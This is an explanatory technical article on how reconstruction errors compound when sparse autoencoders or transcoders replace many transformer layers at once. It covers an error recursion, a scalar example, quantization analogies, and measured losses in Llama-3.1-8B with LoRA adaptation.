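# Compounding error when sparse dictionaries replace many transformer layers at once

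## Sparse dictionaries and how they are spliced into a transformer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the signals inside a neural network to learn how it computes its output. In a language model, these signals are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Sparse dictionaries are used to make them readable. A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time, whose weighted sum rebuilds a signal. Researchers train the dictionary on a finished model without changing the model's weights. They can then splice it in by running the model with the dictionary's output in place of the original signal, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

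Splicing one dictionary into a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, usually does modest damage. But explaining a whole behaviour tends to require dictionaries at many layers. Each later dictionary then works on a signal that the earlier ones have already distorted, so the errors can compound. How they compound depends on the transformer's structure.

### The forward pass

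A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then revises in order. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each part reads from the stream and adds its result back. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, called the attention pattern, and brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP transforms each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

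Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the work that first explored transcoders in detail, write the forward pass as two additions per layer. With $h_\ell$ for the stream entering layer $\ell$, $x_\ell$ for the input to that layer's MLP and $y_\ell$ for the MLP's output, these are

$$x_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad y_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + y_\ell .$$

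After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The equations omit normalization, which rescales the vector before each part uses it. They also differ slightly for the Pythia models, a family common in interpretability research, where attention and the MLP both take $h_\ell$ as input and run in parallel.

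Each attention and MLP part only adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the initial token vector plus the outputs of all the parts so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, shows this by unrolling the recursion. To splice in a dictionary, a researcher therefore only has to replace one term of the sum with another vector of the same size and run the remaining layers as they are.

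### Autoencoders and transcoders

Many neurons in an MLP respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units for describing it. A common hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts share neurons. Sparse dictionaries are meant to separate these concepts by using far more units than the signal has dimensions and allowing only a few to be active on any token.

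A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation from that same activation. Given a vector $a$, for instance the output of an MLP, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one feature, the basic unit of the dictionary. The feature's row in the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the direction it reads from the input, and its column in the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction it writes to the output. The feature's entry in $z$ scales that column, so an entry of 3 adds three times the column to the output and an entry of zero adds nothing.

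A per-layer transcoder has the same form and a different target. It reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat y_\ell = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z_\ell + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

The difference matters for splicing. An SAE on an MLP's output needs the original MLP to run first, since that output is what it reads. A transcoder takes over the MLP's job, and the original MLP need not run at all. (In a cross-layer transcoder, a later variant, a feature can also write to the MLP outputs of the layers above it.)

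Dunefsky and colleagues train their transcoders to minimize

$$\lVert y_\ell - \hat y_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z_\ell \rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term penalizes the reconstruction error and the second penalizes the total activity of the features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Without some such pressure an SAE with more features than dimensions could simply copy its input and explain nothing. With it, the output on any one token is a sum of few enough directions for a person to look at each. Other designs enforce sparsity more directly: TopK keeps the $k$ strongest features on each token and zeroes the rest, while JumpReLU gives every feature a learned threshold. Under any of these rules, allowing fewer active features generally means accepting a larger error.

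*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for the Qwen 3 models, open-weight language models from Alibaba. The residual stream of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 has 4,096 dimensions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, counted about 44 active features per token in one of that model's transcoders, two thirds of the way up the layers.

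It is not settled whether transcoders are less accurate than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues found them equal to or better than SAEs at the same sparsity on GPT2-small and two Pythia models. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a comparable or modestly better trade-off for transcoders in all six comparisons it ran on an image-generating model. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, found transcoders strictly worse across six layers of the 2-billion-parameter model. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how carefully each group tuned its own method. The two kinds of dictionary seem similarly readable. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder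 features and 38 SAE features.

### Why replace many layers at once

The stronger case for transcoders is that they help researchers trace causes. A list of active features at one layer describes what the model represents there, but to explain how those features arose, a researcher has to follow how features at earlier layers influenced them.

With transcoders the direct part of this influence is a simple product. Suppose feature $i$ at an early layer has activation $z_i$ and writes in direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ at a later layer reads in direction $e_j$. The contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ at the same token position is

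$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

If $z_i$ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ contributes 1.5. The activation changes from prompt to prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights of the two transcoders. A similar formula covers influence from another position through an attention head. SAEs don't allow this separation, because a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through the MLP's many neurons, and the strength of the connection then depends on everything else in the input.

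Dunefsky and colleagues tested the approach by working out what a feature in the ninth of GPT2-small's twelve layers responds to, without looking at any text that activates it. They traced its inputs back to earlier features for semicolons at the current token, and for surnames, years and an opening bracket at preceding tokens. They guessed that the feature marks semicolons inside academic citations, and the texts that activate it most strongly did include such semicolons.

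An explanation of this kind needs a readable part at every layer it passes through. If an original MLP remains in the path, some of the influence passes through its neurons unexplained, which is the reason for replacing all the MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "replacement model" for the original model with transcoders in place of every MLP and its attention layers still running as usual. As Shi and colleagues explain, the dot product between two features describes the transcoders, and it describes the original model only to the extent that the transcoders compute what the MLPs compute. The traced connections include no estimate of the transcoders' error.

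### Two ways to test dictionaries at many layers

There are two ways to check that condition across many layers, and they differ in what each dictionary receives as input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) names both.

In the clean-input test, a researcher runs the original model, records the input $x_\ell$ to every MLP, and gives each transcoder its own recorded input. The reconstruction error at layer $\ell$ is then $y_\ell - \hat y_\ell$, the original output minus the transcoder's output, so an error at layer 3 cannot affect the error measured at layer 4. The researcher can also add all the transcoder outputs into the residual stream and examine the final prediction. The errors then accumulate in the sum, but they still don't affect the input to any transcoder.

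In the error-propagating test, the transcoders run in sequence. The one at the lowest layer receives the original input and makes some error. That error enters the stream, so the next transcoder receives an altered vector $\tilde x_\ell$ in place of $x_\ell$ and adds its own error, and so on through the higher layers. Compounding appears only in this test. If three transcoders each leave a tenth of their MLP's variation unexplained on clean inputs, those results don't show how the third behaves when the first two have changed its input.

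Transcoders are likely to do worse in a replacement model because they normally learn from the original model's activations. Ameisen and colleagues note that running their replacement model gives their transcoders inputs from outside the training distribution. A transcoder that copied its MLP exactly would do equally well in both tests and in the single-layer test that Bushnaq and colleagues add, where one transcoder replaces one MLP and every other layer stays original. Most evaluations of individual dictionaries also replace only one layer, so they cannot measure how one dictionary responds to another's errors.

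### The measures

Two measures describe a dictionary at its own layer. The normalized reconstruction error is the share of variance left unexplained, which Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define for each layer as

$$\mathrm{FVU}_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y_\ell - \hat y_\ell\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y_\ell - \bar y_\ell\rVert_2^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens and $\bar y_\ell$ is the average MLP output. If the outputs lie at a mean squared distance of 4 from their average, and the dictionary misses them by a mean squared distance of 1, the error is 0.25, or 25%. A dictionary that always returned the average output would score 100%. Worse is possible: Shabalin and Piotrowski got above 100% on a Gemma 3 model when they kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and made no other correction.

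An average over layers can hide large differences between them. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed ten active features per token in every layer of a 36-layer Qwen 3 model, about 28% of the variance went unexplained on average. The figure was between 5% and 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer.

$L_0$ is the average number of features active per token. If a dictionary uses 8, 12 and 10 features on three tokens, its $L_0$ is 10. Reconstruction error is hard to interpret without $L_0$, since a dictionary can reduce the error by activating more features. Some papers report $L_0$ per layer and others report it over the whole model, so the ten features per layer in the Qwen example appear in the paper as a budget of 360. Bushnaq and colleagues add that $L_0$ is not quite comparable between designs, because a cross-layer feature counts once even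 if it writes to many layers.

The remaining measures concern the model's final output. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the two groups of measures "reconstruction" and "replacement", and find that a method can do better on one while doing worse on the other. The output measures include any compounding when they are computed in the error-propagating test. A hypothetical example can illustrate all of the output measures. The vocabulary has three words, to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Splicing in dictionaries changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

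Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text and measured in nats. If that probability falls from 0.7 to 0.5 for one token, the loss on that token rises from 0.357 to 0.693, an added loss of 0.336 nats. The compound cross-entropy loss is the loss with all the chosen dictionaries spliced in at once.

Added loss is hard to judge without a reference point. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) compares it with the loss of the same model earlier in training. On the paper's test prompts, the small model Pythia 160M has a loss of 3.19 nats, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 24. Replacing a single MLP with a transcoder raised the loss to that of a version trained on only a quarter of the data. Added loss can also be compared with the increase from disabling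 the MLP altogether. In the GPT2-small layer that Dunefsky and colleagues tested, replacing the MLP's output with its average raised the loss by roughly a tenth of a nat, so even a poor transcoder there would add little loss.

KL divergence compares the new probabilities $q$ with the original probabilities $p$, whatever token comes next:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

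In the toy case, the KL divergence is 0.085 nats; it would be zero if the predictions had not changed. KL divergence can detect a change that loss misses. For example, if the second word comes next, the loss falls from 1.609 to 1.204, so the altered model appears to have improved even though its predictions have moved away from those of the model it is meant to reproduce.

Top-1 agreement is the fraction of cases in which both models rank the same token first. It is the easiest measure to understand, but also the coarsest. The toy models agree because both rank the first word highest, even though its probability has dropped by 0.2. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 has 98.7% top-1 agreement with the original. Such figures depend heavily on the prompts, because many tokens are easy to predict. Ameisen and colleagues keep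 only prompts that the original model completes correctly with less than 80% confidence, where a small shift in probabilities is more likely to change the top-ranked token.

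## How an error at one layer reaches the layers after it

A layer can pass on errors from the transcoders below it unchanged, shrink them or enlarge them, and its own transcoder adds a further error. A recursion, a formula that gives the error after a layer from the error before it, treats these effects separately.

### The error recursion

Suppose per-layer transcoders replace all the MLPs. Let $h_\ell$ be the stream entering layer $\ell$ in the original model and $\tilde h_\ell$ the stream entering the same layer in the replacement model. The stream error is the difference

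$$\delta_\ell = h_\ell - \tilde h_\ell .$$

It is zero before the first layer, because both models start from the same token vectors.

Write $F_\ell$ for the whole original layer, attention and MLP together, and $r_\ell(x) = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x) - T_\ell(x)$ for the error that the transcoder $T_\ell$ makes on an input $x$. The original layer turns $h_\ell$ into $F_\ell(h_\ell)$. The layer with the transcoder turns $\tilde h_\ell$ into $F_\ell(\tilde h_\ell) - r_\ell(\tilde x_\ell)$, where $\tilde x_\ell$ is the distorted input to the MLP. Subtracting one from the other, then adding and subtracting $r_\ell(x_\ell)$, gives

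$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \underbrace{F_\ell(h_\ell) - F_\ell(\tilde h_\ell)}_{\text{propagated error}} + \underbrace{r_\ell(x_\ell)}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{r_\ell(\tilde x_\ell) - r_\ell(x_\ell)}_{\text{extra error}} .$$

The propagated error is what the incoming error becomes after passing through the original layer. The new error is the error the transcoder makes on clean input. The extra error is the change in the transcoder's error when the incoming error distorts its input.

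In a one-dimensional example, the input to an MLP layer is 5.0 in the original model and 4.8 in the replacement model, so the incoming error is 0.2. The MLP would add 2.0 on the clean input and 1.9 on the distorted one, while the transcoder would add 1.95 and 1.7. The original stream ends at 7.0 and the replacement at 6.5, a total error of 0.5. Of this, 0.3 is propagated error, 0.05 is new error and 0.15 is extra error. A test on clean input would measure only the 0.05 of new error.

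For small errors, a derivative can stand in for the propagated error:

$$F_\ell(h_\ell) - F_\ell(\tilde h_\ell) \approx J_\ell\,\delta_\ell .$$

Here $J_\ell$ is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each output number changes per small change in each input number. Since the layer adds its attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream, $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of those outputs. An error therefore passes through unchanged unless it alters those outputs, which can partly cancel the error or make it larger. Attention also carries errors from earlier token positions to later ones, so $\delta_\ell$ has to cover all positions.

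The extra error is also the difference between the change that the distorted input causes in the transcoder's output and the change it would cause in the MLP's. It arises because the propagated error in the formula is calculated from the MLP's response, while the replacement model runs the transcoder instead. The extra error is zero if the transcoder's output changes with its input exactly as the MLP's does, but training on the original model's activations does not ensure this.

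Some indirect evidence suggests that unfamiliar inputs make the error worse. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) applies SAEs to inputs unlike a model's training data and finds that these inputs need more active features and often have a larger reconstruction error. Those inputs were unusual in content, though, whereas a transcoder in a replacement model receives activations from ordinary text, distorted by earlier transcoders. The extra error can also offset other errors and reduce the total.

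### Overwriting the stream and adding to it

The recursion takes a different form for SAEs on the residual stream. Such an SAE, written $S$ below, overwrites the whole stream with its reconstruction. If the stream should be $h$ and arrives as $\tilde h$, the error afterwards is

$$h - S(\tilde h) = \big[h - S(h)\big] + \big[S(h) - S(\tilde h)\big] .$$

The incoming error reaches the next layer only by changing the SAE's output. If the same features are active with and without the error, the SAE multiplies the error by the encoder rows of those features and then by their decoder columns. Any part of the error that is orthogonal to all of those encoder rows disappears. The error can grow if several active features respond to the same part of it and their decoder columns point in similar directions.

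A transcoder supplies only the vector that the MLP would have added to the residual stream, so an error already in the stream bypasses it. Even a perfect transcoder would leave that error in place, except where the original MLP's output would have counteracted it.

Overwriting the residual stream also creates a problem, because the SAE's new error affects everything the model has accumulated so far, not just one layer's contribution. Shi and colleagues cite a circuit study that used SAEs on the stream and on the attention and MLP outputs, and added vectors to restore what each SAE missed. Removing these vectors from the stream severely disrupted the model, while removing them from the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

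Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, spliced residual-stream SAEs into four layers of Pythia-1.4B, first one at a time and then together, and compared the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages. For ordinary SAEs, the joint damage was well below the sum, especially when few features were active. This fits the overwriting picture, since a later SAE cannot discard what an earlier one has already discarded. It could also mean that the loss rises more slowly once the predictions are already poor. Either way, the result does not show that later layers damped the error.

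The same paper proposes a design that reduces the extra error. A linear map plus a constant predicts much of a later activation from an earlier one, so each later SAE is trained only on what this map cannot predict. During splicing, the method computes the prediction from the previous SAE's reconstruction and subtracts it from the stream before applying the next SAE. If an earlier error reaches the later layer mainly through the linear relation, the subtraction removes most of it from the SAE's input, which is then closer to the training data. The method afterwards adds the prediction back, so the earlier error remains in the stream.

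### A scalar example over twelve layers

Replacing each vector with a single number makes the effect of depth easy to compute. Let every layer add a new error of size 0.1, and let every layer multiply the incoming error by the same gain $g$. Leave out the extra error for now. If all the errors point in the same direction, their sizes add, and after 12 layers the total is

$$0.1\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{11}) = 0.1\,\frac{1-g^{12}}{1-g} \quad (g \neq 1).$$

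If the errors are independent, they tend to be at right angles to one another in a space of many dimensions. Their squares then add, and the typical total is

$$0.1\,\sqrt{1 + g^2 + g^4 + \dots + g^{22}} .$$

| Gain per layer | Independent errors | Aligned errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| 1.2 | 1.34 | 3.96 |

The new error is the same in all six cases, so the clean-input test would score them equally, but the largest total is more than twenty times the smallest. At gain 1, alignment alone changes the total by a factor of about 3.5. Errors that oppose one another could give totals below those in either column.

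The gain also determines which layers matter most. At gain 1.2, the first layer's error of 0.1 grows to 0.74 by the end, so improving an early transcoder reduces the final error more than improving a late one by the same amount. At gain 0.8, the same error shrinks to less than 0.01, and the total error from all layers cannot exceed 0.5 however many layers follow.

Extra error in the same direction as the incoming error acts like a higher gain. Suppose the layers pass errors on unchanged, and each transcoder adds an extra error equal to a tenth of the incoming one, in the same direction. The effective gain is then 1.1, and the total when errors align rises from 1.2 to 2.1.

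Some models run their layers more than once to produce an output. The image generator in *DifFRACT* runs its 16 layers four times per image, and each run starts from the previous run's result. *DifFRACT* warns that small errors at single layers can therefore compound over both the layers and the runs. The replacement model still produced qualitatively the same images.

### Where the linear picture breaks down

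A constant gain assumes that doubling the incoming error doubles its effect. Feature thresholds, attention patterns and normalization can each break this rule.

A small error at one layer can push a feature at a later layer across its activation threshold. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.0 and a pre-activation of 1.02 on a clean input, so it outputs 1.02 times its decoder direction. If an earlier error lowers the pre-activation to 0.98, the feature switches off and outputs nothing. A change of 0.04 in the pre-activation has caused a change of 1.02 in the output, and features at later layers that depend on this one may switch off in turn. The derivative doesn't capture this jump because it only describes the feature on one side of the threshold. A plain ReLU feature has no jump, since its output falls continuously to zero and only its slope changes there. TopK dictionaries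 can also jump, because whether a feature stays active depends on the pre-activations of the other features. When two features are nearly tied for the last place, a slight error can remove one entirely and activate the other at full strength. The swap does little harm if the two have similar decoder directions.

An error in the stream can shift attention patterns because it changes the query and key vectors that each head computes from the stream. A head scores each earlier position by comparing the current position's query with the earlier position's key, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. If two positions have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the head gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If errors move the scores to 1.4 and 1.6, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55, and the head takes most of its information from the other token. If the two tokens are the names of different people,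 the head may copy the wrong name. The size of the resulting error depends on how much the two tokens' information differs, which may have little to do with the size of the original error.

Before each part of the model reads the residual stream, normalization divides the stream by a measure of its length, usually the root mean square of its entries. An error in one direction can therefore weaken everything else the part reads. If a stream of length 10 gains an error of length 5 at right angles to it, its length becomes about 11.2, and the part reads the original content at about 89% of its former strength.

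Normalization can also remove an error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope's SAEs are about 10% shorter than the activations they replace. If a reconstruction differed from the original only in length, normalization would cancel the difference, and the next component would produce its usual output. But the component would add this output to a residual stream that is still too short, so the output would have too much weight in later layers.

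Researchers can prevent an error from changing the attention patterns and normalization denominators on a given prompt by freezing both at their original values. The error can still push features in later layers across their thresholds.

### Dictionary errors are not random noise

How far errors compound depends on their direction as well as their size. Several experiments show that dictionary errors do not behave like random noise, so the independent column of the table is not a reliable guide. Nearly all of these experiments, though, concern SAEs rather than transcoders.

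One line of work compares an SAE's error with a random error of equal size by measuring how much each changes the model's predictions. In GPT2-small, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the predictions far more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The result puzzled researchers when it appeared in 2024, because SAE training treats all errors of the same length as equally bad.

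Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the gap on about two million tokens but found that most of it came from the choice of random direction. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Directions drawn uniformly at random don't reflect this, and the model responds to them only weakly. They therefore used differences between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Moving an activation along these directions did about as much damage as the SAE's error. The match was close at layer 6 and varied considerably at other layers.

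SAE errors tend to lie in directions that the rest of the model responds to, though they are not uniquely harmful. Measuring the gain with uniform noise would therefore underestimate it for SAE errors. The errors of sparser SAEs were also more harmful per unit of length, so lowering $L_0$ can do more harm than the increase in reconstruction error suggests.

The damage also doesn't grow evenly with the size of the error. When Lee and Heimersheim moved an activation further along a given direction, the predictions barely changed at first, a stretch called a plateau, and then shifted roughly in proportion to the distance. Later layers absorb errors within the plateau, but several small errors that are harmless individually may together move the residual stream beyond it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) finds such plateaus around activations that the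 model itself produces, but not around artificial activations assembled from SAE features. If spliced-in reconstructions resemble the artificial ones, a replacement model may tolerate less further error than the original does. That is a guess, because the artificial activations were not reconstructions of real ones.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the error can be predicted from the activation that the SAE reconstructs. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and tested on the rest. The regressions explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Scores for the error vector itself were lower, at 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. Shi and colleagues caution that these lower scores are averages over separate coordinates, so they don't measure the share of the total error that can be predicted.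 Even so, random noise would have scored close to zero.

The 10% shrinkage might explain part of the predictable error, but not all of it. Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the predicted error and the activation, whereas pure shrinkage would give a value near 1. They also found that large SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. Both the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error increase the spliced model's loss. When they restored either part, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size.

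If the error at each layer is partly a linear function of the activation there, and neighbouring activations are largely linear functions of one another, then errors at neighbouring layers probably share some structure, which makes it more plausible that they align. This applies most directly to SAEs on the residual stream. A transcoder's error is only in its approximation of one MLP's output, and the outputs of successive MLPs may have much less in common than successive states of the residual stream.

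In the nearest direct test, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error of an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from SAE reconstructions of the parts that feed into it (the previous state of the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and the MLP). These reconstructions explained at most about 10% of the error. However, the regression used the earlier SAEs' outputs, not their errors, and the layer-20 SAE received a clean activation. The result shows that a little of the error can be traced to earlier components, but not whether errors at successive layers point in the same direction.

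### Measured gains in quantized models

Researchers have measured the gain at each layer in an analogous case, quantization. Quantizing a model means storing its weights with fewer bits, for example 3 instead of 16, which saves memory but makes every weight slightly wrong. Each quantized layer therefore makes its own error while working on input that earlier quantized layers have distorted.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, split the error after each layer in the same way as the recursion above, with the quantized layer in the place of the layer with a transcoder. They measure error as a ratio, the squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the original activation. With $R_\ell$ for the ratio on entering layer $\ell$, $Q_\ell$ for the new error and $G_\ell$ for the gain, their simplified recursion is

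$$R_{\ell+1} \approx G_\ell R_\ell + Q_\ell .$$

They applied it to five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, all quantized to 3 bits. Propagated error made up most of the total in the early, middle and late layers, while new error was noticeable mainly in the early layers. The part corresponding to the extra error stayed comparatively small.

The gain depended on model size. In the middle layers, the smaller models kept amplifying the error, while the larger models mostly passed it on unchanged or damped it slightly, apart from isolated layers with high gain. The larger models also tended to introduce smaller new errors. Together, these two differences are consistent with the larger models' better tolerance of quantization. At 3 bits, the 0.6-billion-parameter model kept about 31% of its above-chance performance on a set of benchmarks, and the 14-billion-parameter model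 kept about 88%.

These gains can't be compared directly with those in the scalar example because Zhou and colleagues square the error. If the stream keeps the same length, a value of 1.44 for $G_\ell$ corresponds to a gain of 1.2 in the example. If the stream grows from layer to layer, a constant ratio means the error is growing too.

Their simplified recursion also omits the overlap between propagated and new error, so it would predict too small a total if the two were strongly aligned. But its predictions closely matched the measured error, which suggests that quantization errors combine more like the independent errors in the table than the aligned ones.

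Dictionaries may not limit error as well as quantization does. A quantized layer is the original layer with slightly altered weights, so it should respond to a distorted input much as the original does, which would keep the extra error small. A transcoder computes its output differently from the MLP, using features that can switch on or off. It also describes each token with only a few dozen features, which may produce more systematic errors than rounding does. The quantization findings most likely to apply to dictionaries are that the gain varies between layers and between models, and that a layer can damp an error as well as amplify it.

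A second analogy comes from work on transferring stored context between models. A language model keeps the keys and values that its attention layers have computed for earlier tokens, in a store called the KV cache. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, train a network to convert one model's cache into a form that another model can use. The conversion is imperfect, so the receiving model starts with errors at the layers where the converted entries come in. If no layer's added output can change by more than $c$ times the change in its input, an error $s$ that enters at layer $k$ satisfies

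$$\lVert s_L \rVert \le (1+c)^{L-k}\,\lVert s_k \rVert$$

at the final layer $L$. This is the scalar example again, with a gain of $1+c$. It is a worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller.

Lee and colleagues also found evidence that later layers correct errors. They converted the cache for six consecutive layers of GPT-2 at a time, starting from different depths. The loss was highest when the six layers were near the bottom, where the error has many layers to spread through, or near the top, where few layers remain to correct it. It was lowest in between. They also split the final error into components. As the converted layers moved up, the correction against the error's original direction weakened, while the component at right angles to that direction hardly changed. Later layers can therefore reduce the error in its original direction and still leave error in other directions.

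### Which terms have been measured for dictionaries

The new error is the best documented part of the recursion, because papers on dictionaries routinely report the share of variance each dictionary leaves unexplained on clean inputs, often layer by layer.

Researchers have measured propagated error mainly by its effect on the final predictions. Lee and Heimersheim, for example, perturbed an activation at layer 6 and recorded the change in the output, which combines the responses of all the later layers. Their result cannot show whether layer 7 amplified the error and layer 10 damped it, or the reverse. Researchers have published how much single layers amplify or damp error in quantized models, but no one seems to have published comparable measurements for dictionary errors.

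Extra error does not appear to have been measured separately either. Poduval and colleagues find a much larger loss in the error-propagating test than in the clean-input test. The difference includes the propagated error and the extra error, so we cannot tell from it whether the original layers amplified the errors or the SAEs reconstructed distorted inputs poorly. The distinction matters because training on distorted inputs could reduce the extra error, but would not by itself reduce the original layers' response to an error already in the stream.

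How closely errors at different layers align also seems to be unknown for transcoders, although in the scalar example alignment matters as much as a substantial change in gain. Researchers could measure all these quantities with the method Zhou and colleagues used. They would run each original layer on the distorted stream to find the propagated error, and each transcoder on the clean stream to find the new error. Subtracting both from the observed error would give the extra error, and the angles between the error vectors would show how closely they align.

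## Measured damage when many layers are replaced together

Several groups have measured how the combined error of many dictionaries affects a model's output. Nearly all used the error-propagating test, without correcting the errors. The experiments differ in the kind of model, the parts replaced and the measure of damage.

### Several SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted up to 15 SAEs at once into Meta's 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs come from Llama Scope, a public collection. Each has 131,072 features, keeps 50 active per token, and overwrites the residual stream after its layer. Chen and colleagues measured the damage using compound cross-entropy loss, a metric from Lai and Heimersheim (2024), who trained SAEs and a small language model together from scratch.

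| SAEs | Spliced in after layers | Compound loss (nats) | Equivalent probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 1 in 35 |
| 5 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | almost 10 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 7.83 | 1 in 2,500 |

With one SAE after layer 16, the loss was somewhat above 2.45 nats. With five SAEs, the model was close to useless. Chen and colleagues point out that it did worse than a unigram model, which predicts each token from its overall frequency alone. Guessing uniformly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8 nats.

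The loss with seven SAEs is about 2 nats lower than with five, which suggests that the number of SAEs isn't the only factor. Chen and colleagues spaced each set evenly through the model, so the sets of five and seven have only layers 12 and 24 in common. The set of five includes an SAE after layer 30, with only two layers left before the output, while the set of seven stops at layer 28. The SAEs at layers 6 or 18 may also be worse than their neighbours. To separate the effects of number and location, one would have to add SAEs one at a time to a fixed set, or splice in sets of the same size at different depths.

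The loss is also harder to interpret at this level. A model that has lost all information about the context can still match the unigram model's loss by predicting common tokens. A loss higher than that means the model is assigning high probability to wrong tokens. The model with five SAEs may therefore retain about as much information as the one with seven, but assign higher probability to wrong tokens.

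The jump from three SAEs to five is better evidence of compounding. Both sets include layer 30, so if each SAE simply added its own damage to the loss, the SAEs after layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 would have to add over 6 nats more than those after layers 10 and 20. That is at least 1.5 nats each on average, whereas all three SAEs in the smaller set together raised the loss by only about 1 nat more than the single SAE at layer 16 did. One very poor SAE could account for the jump, but compounding seems more likely. In Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues found that the joint damage was less than the sum of the damage from each SAE. Their comparison is cleaner because they also tested each SAE alone. Both results may be right, because the models, the SAEs and the layers all differ.

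### Adapting the model to its dictionaries

Chen and colleagues reduced most of this damage by changing the language model and leaving the SAEs as they were. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$\hat h(x) = W_0 x + A B x .$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, $A$ has 64 columns and $B$ has 64 rows, so together they hold about half a million numbers, and training changes only these.

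Training kept all the SAEs in a set in place at once and adjusted the adapters to minimize the KL divergence between the predictions with the SAEs and the original model's predictions. The loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78 nats with seven SAEs and from 3.55 to 2.45 with three. The loss of 2.45 is lower than the loss with a single SAE and no adapters.

These improvements suggest that much of the damage is systematic, because a small fixed change to the weights could not undo random errors. For a single SAE, Chen and colleagues got much of the benefit by adapting only the layer directly after it. An adapter there cannot recover information that the SAE has discarded, but it can rescale a reconstruction that is consistently too short. It can also make the layer less sensitive to directions in which the SAE often errs, which lowers the gain for those errors in the error recursion. With several SAEs,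 adapters at earlier layers can also produce activations that later SAEs reconstruct more easily.

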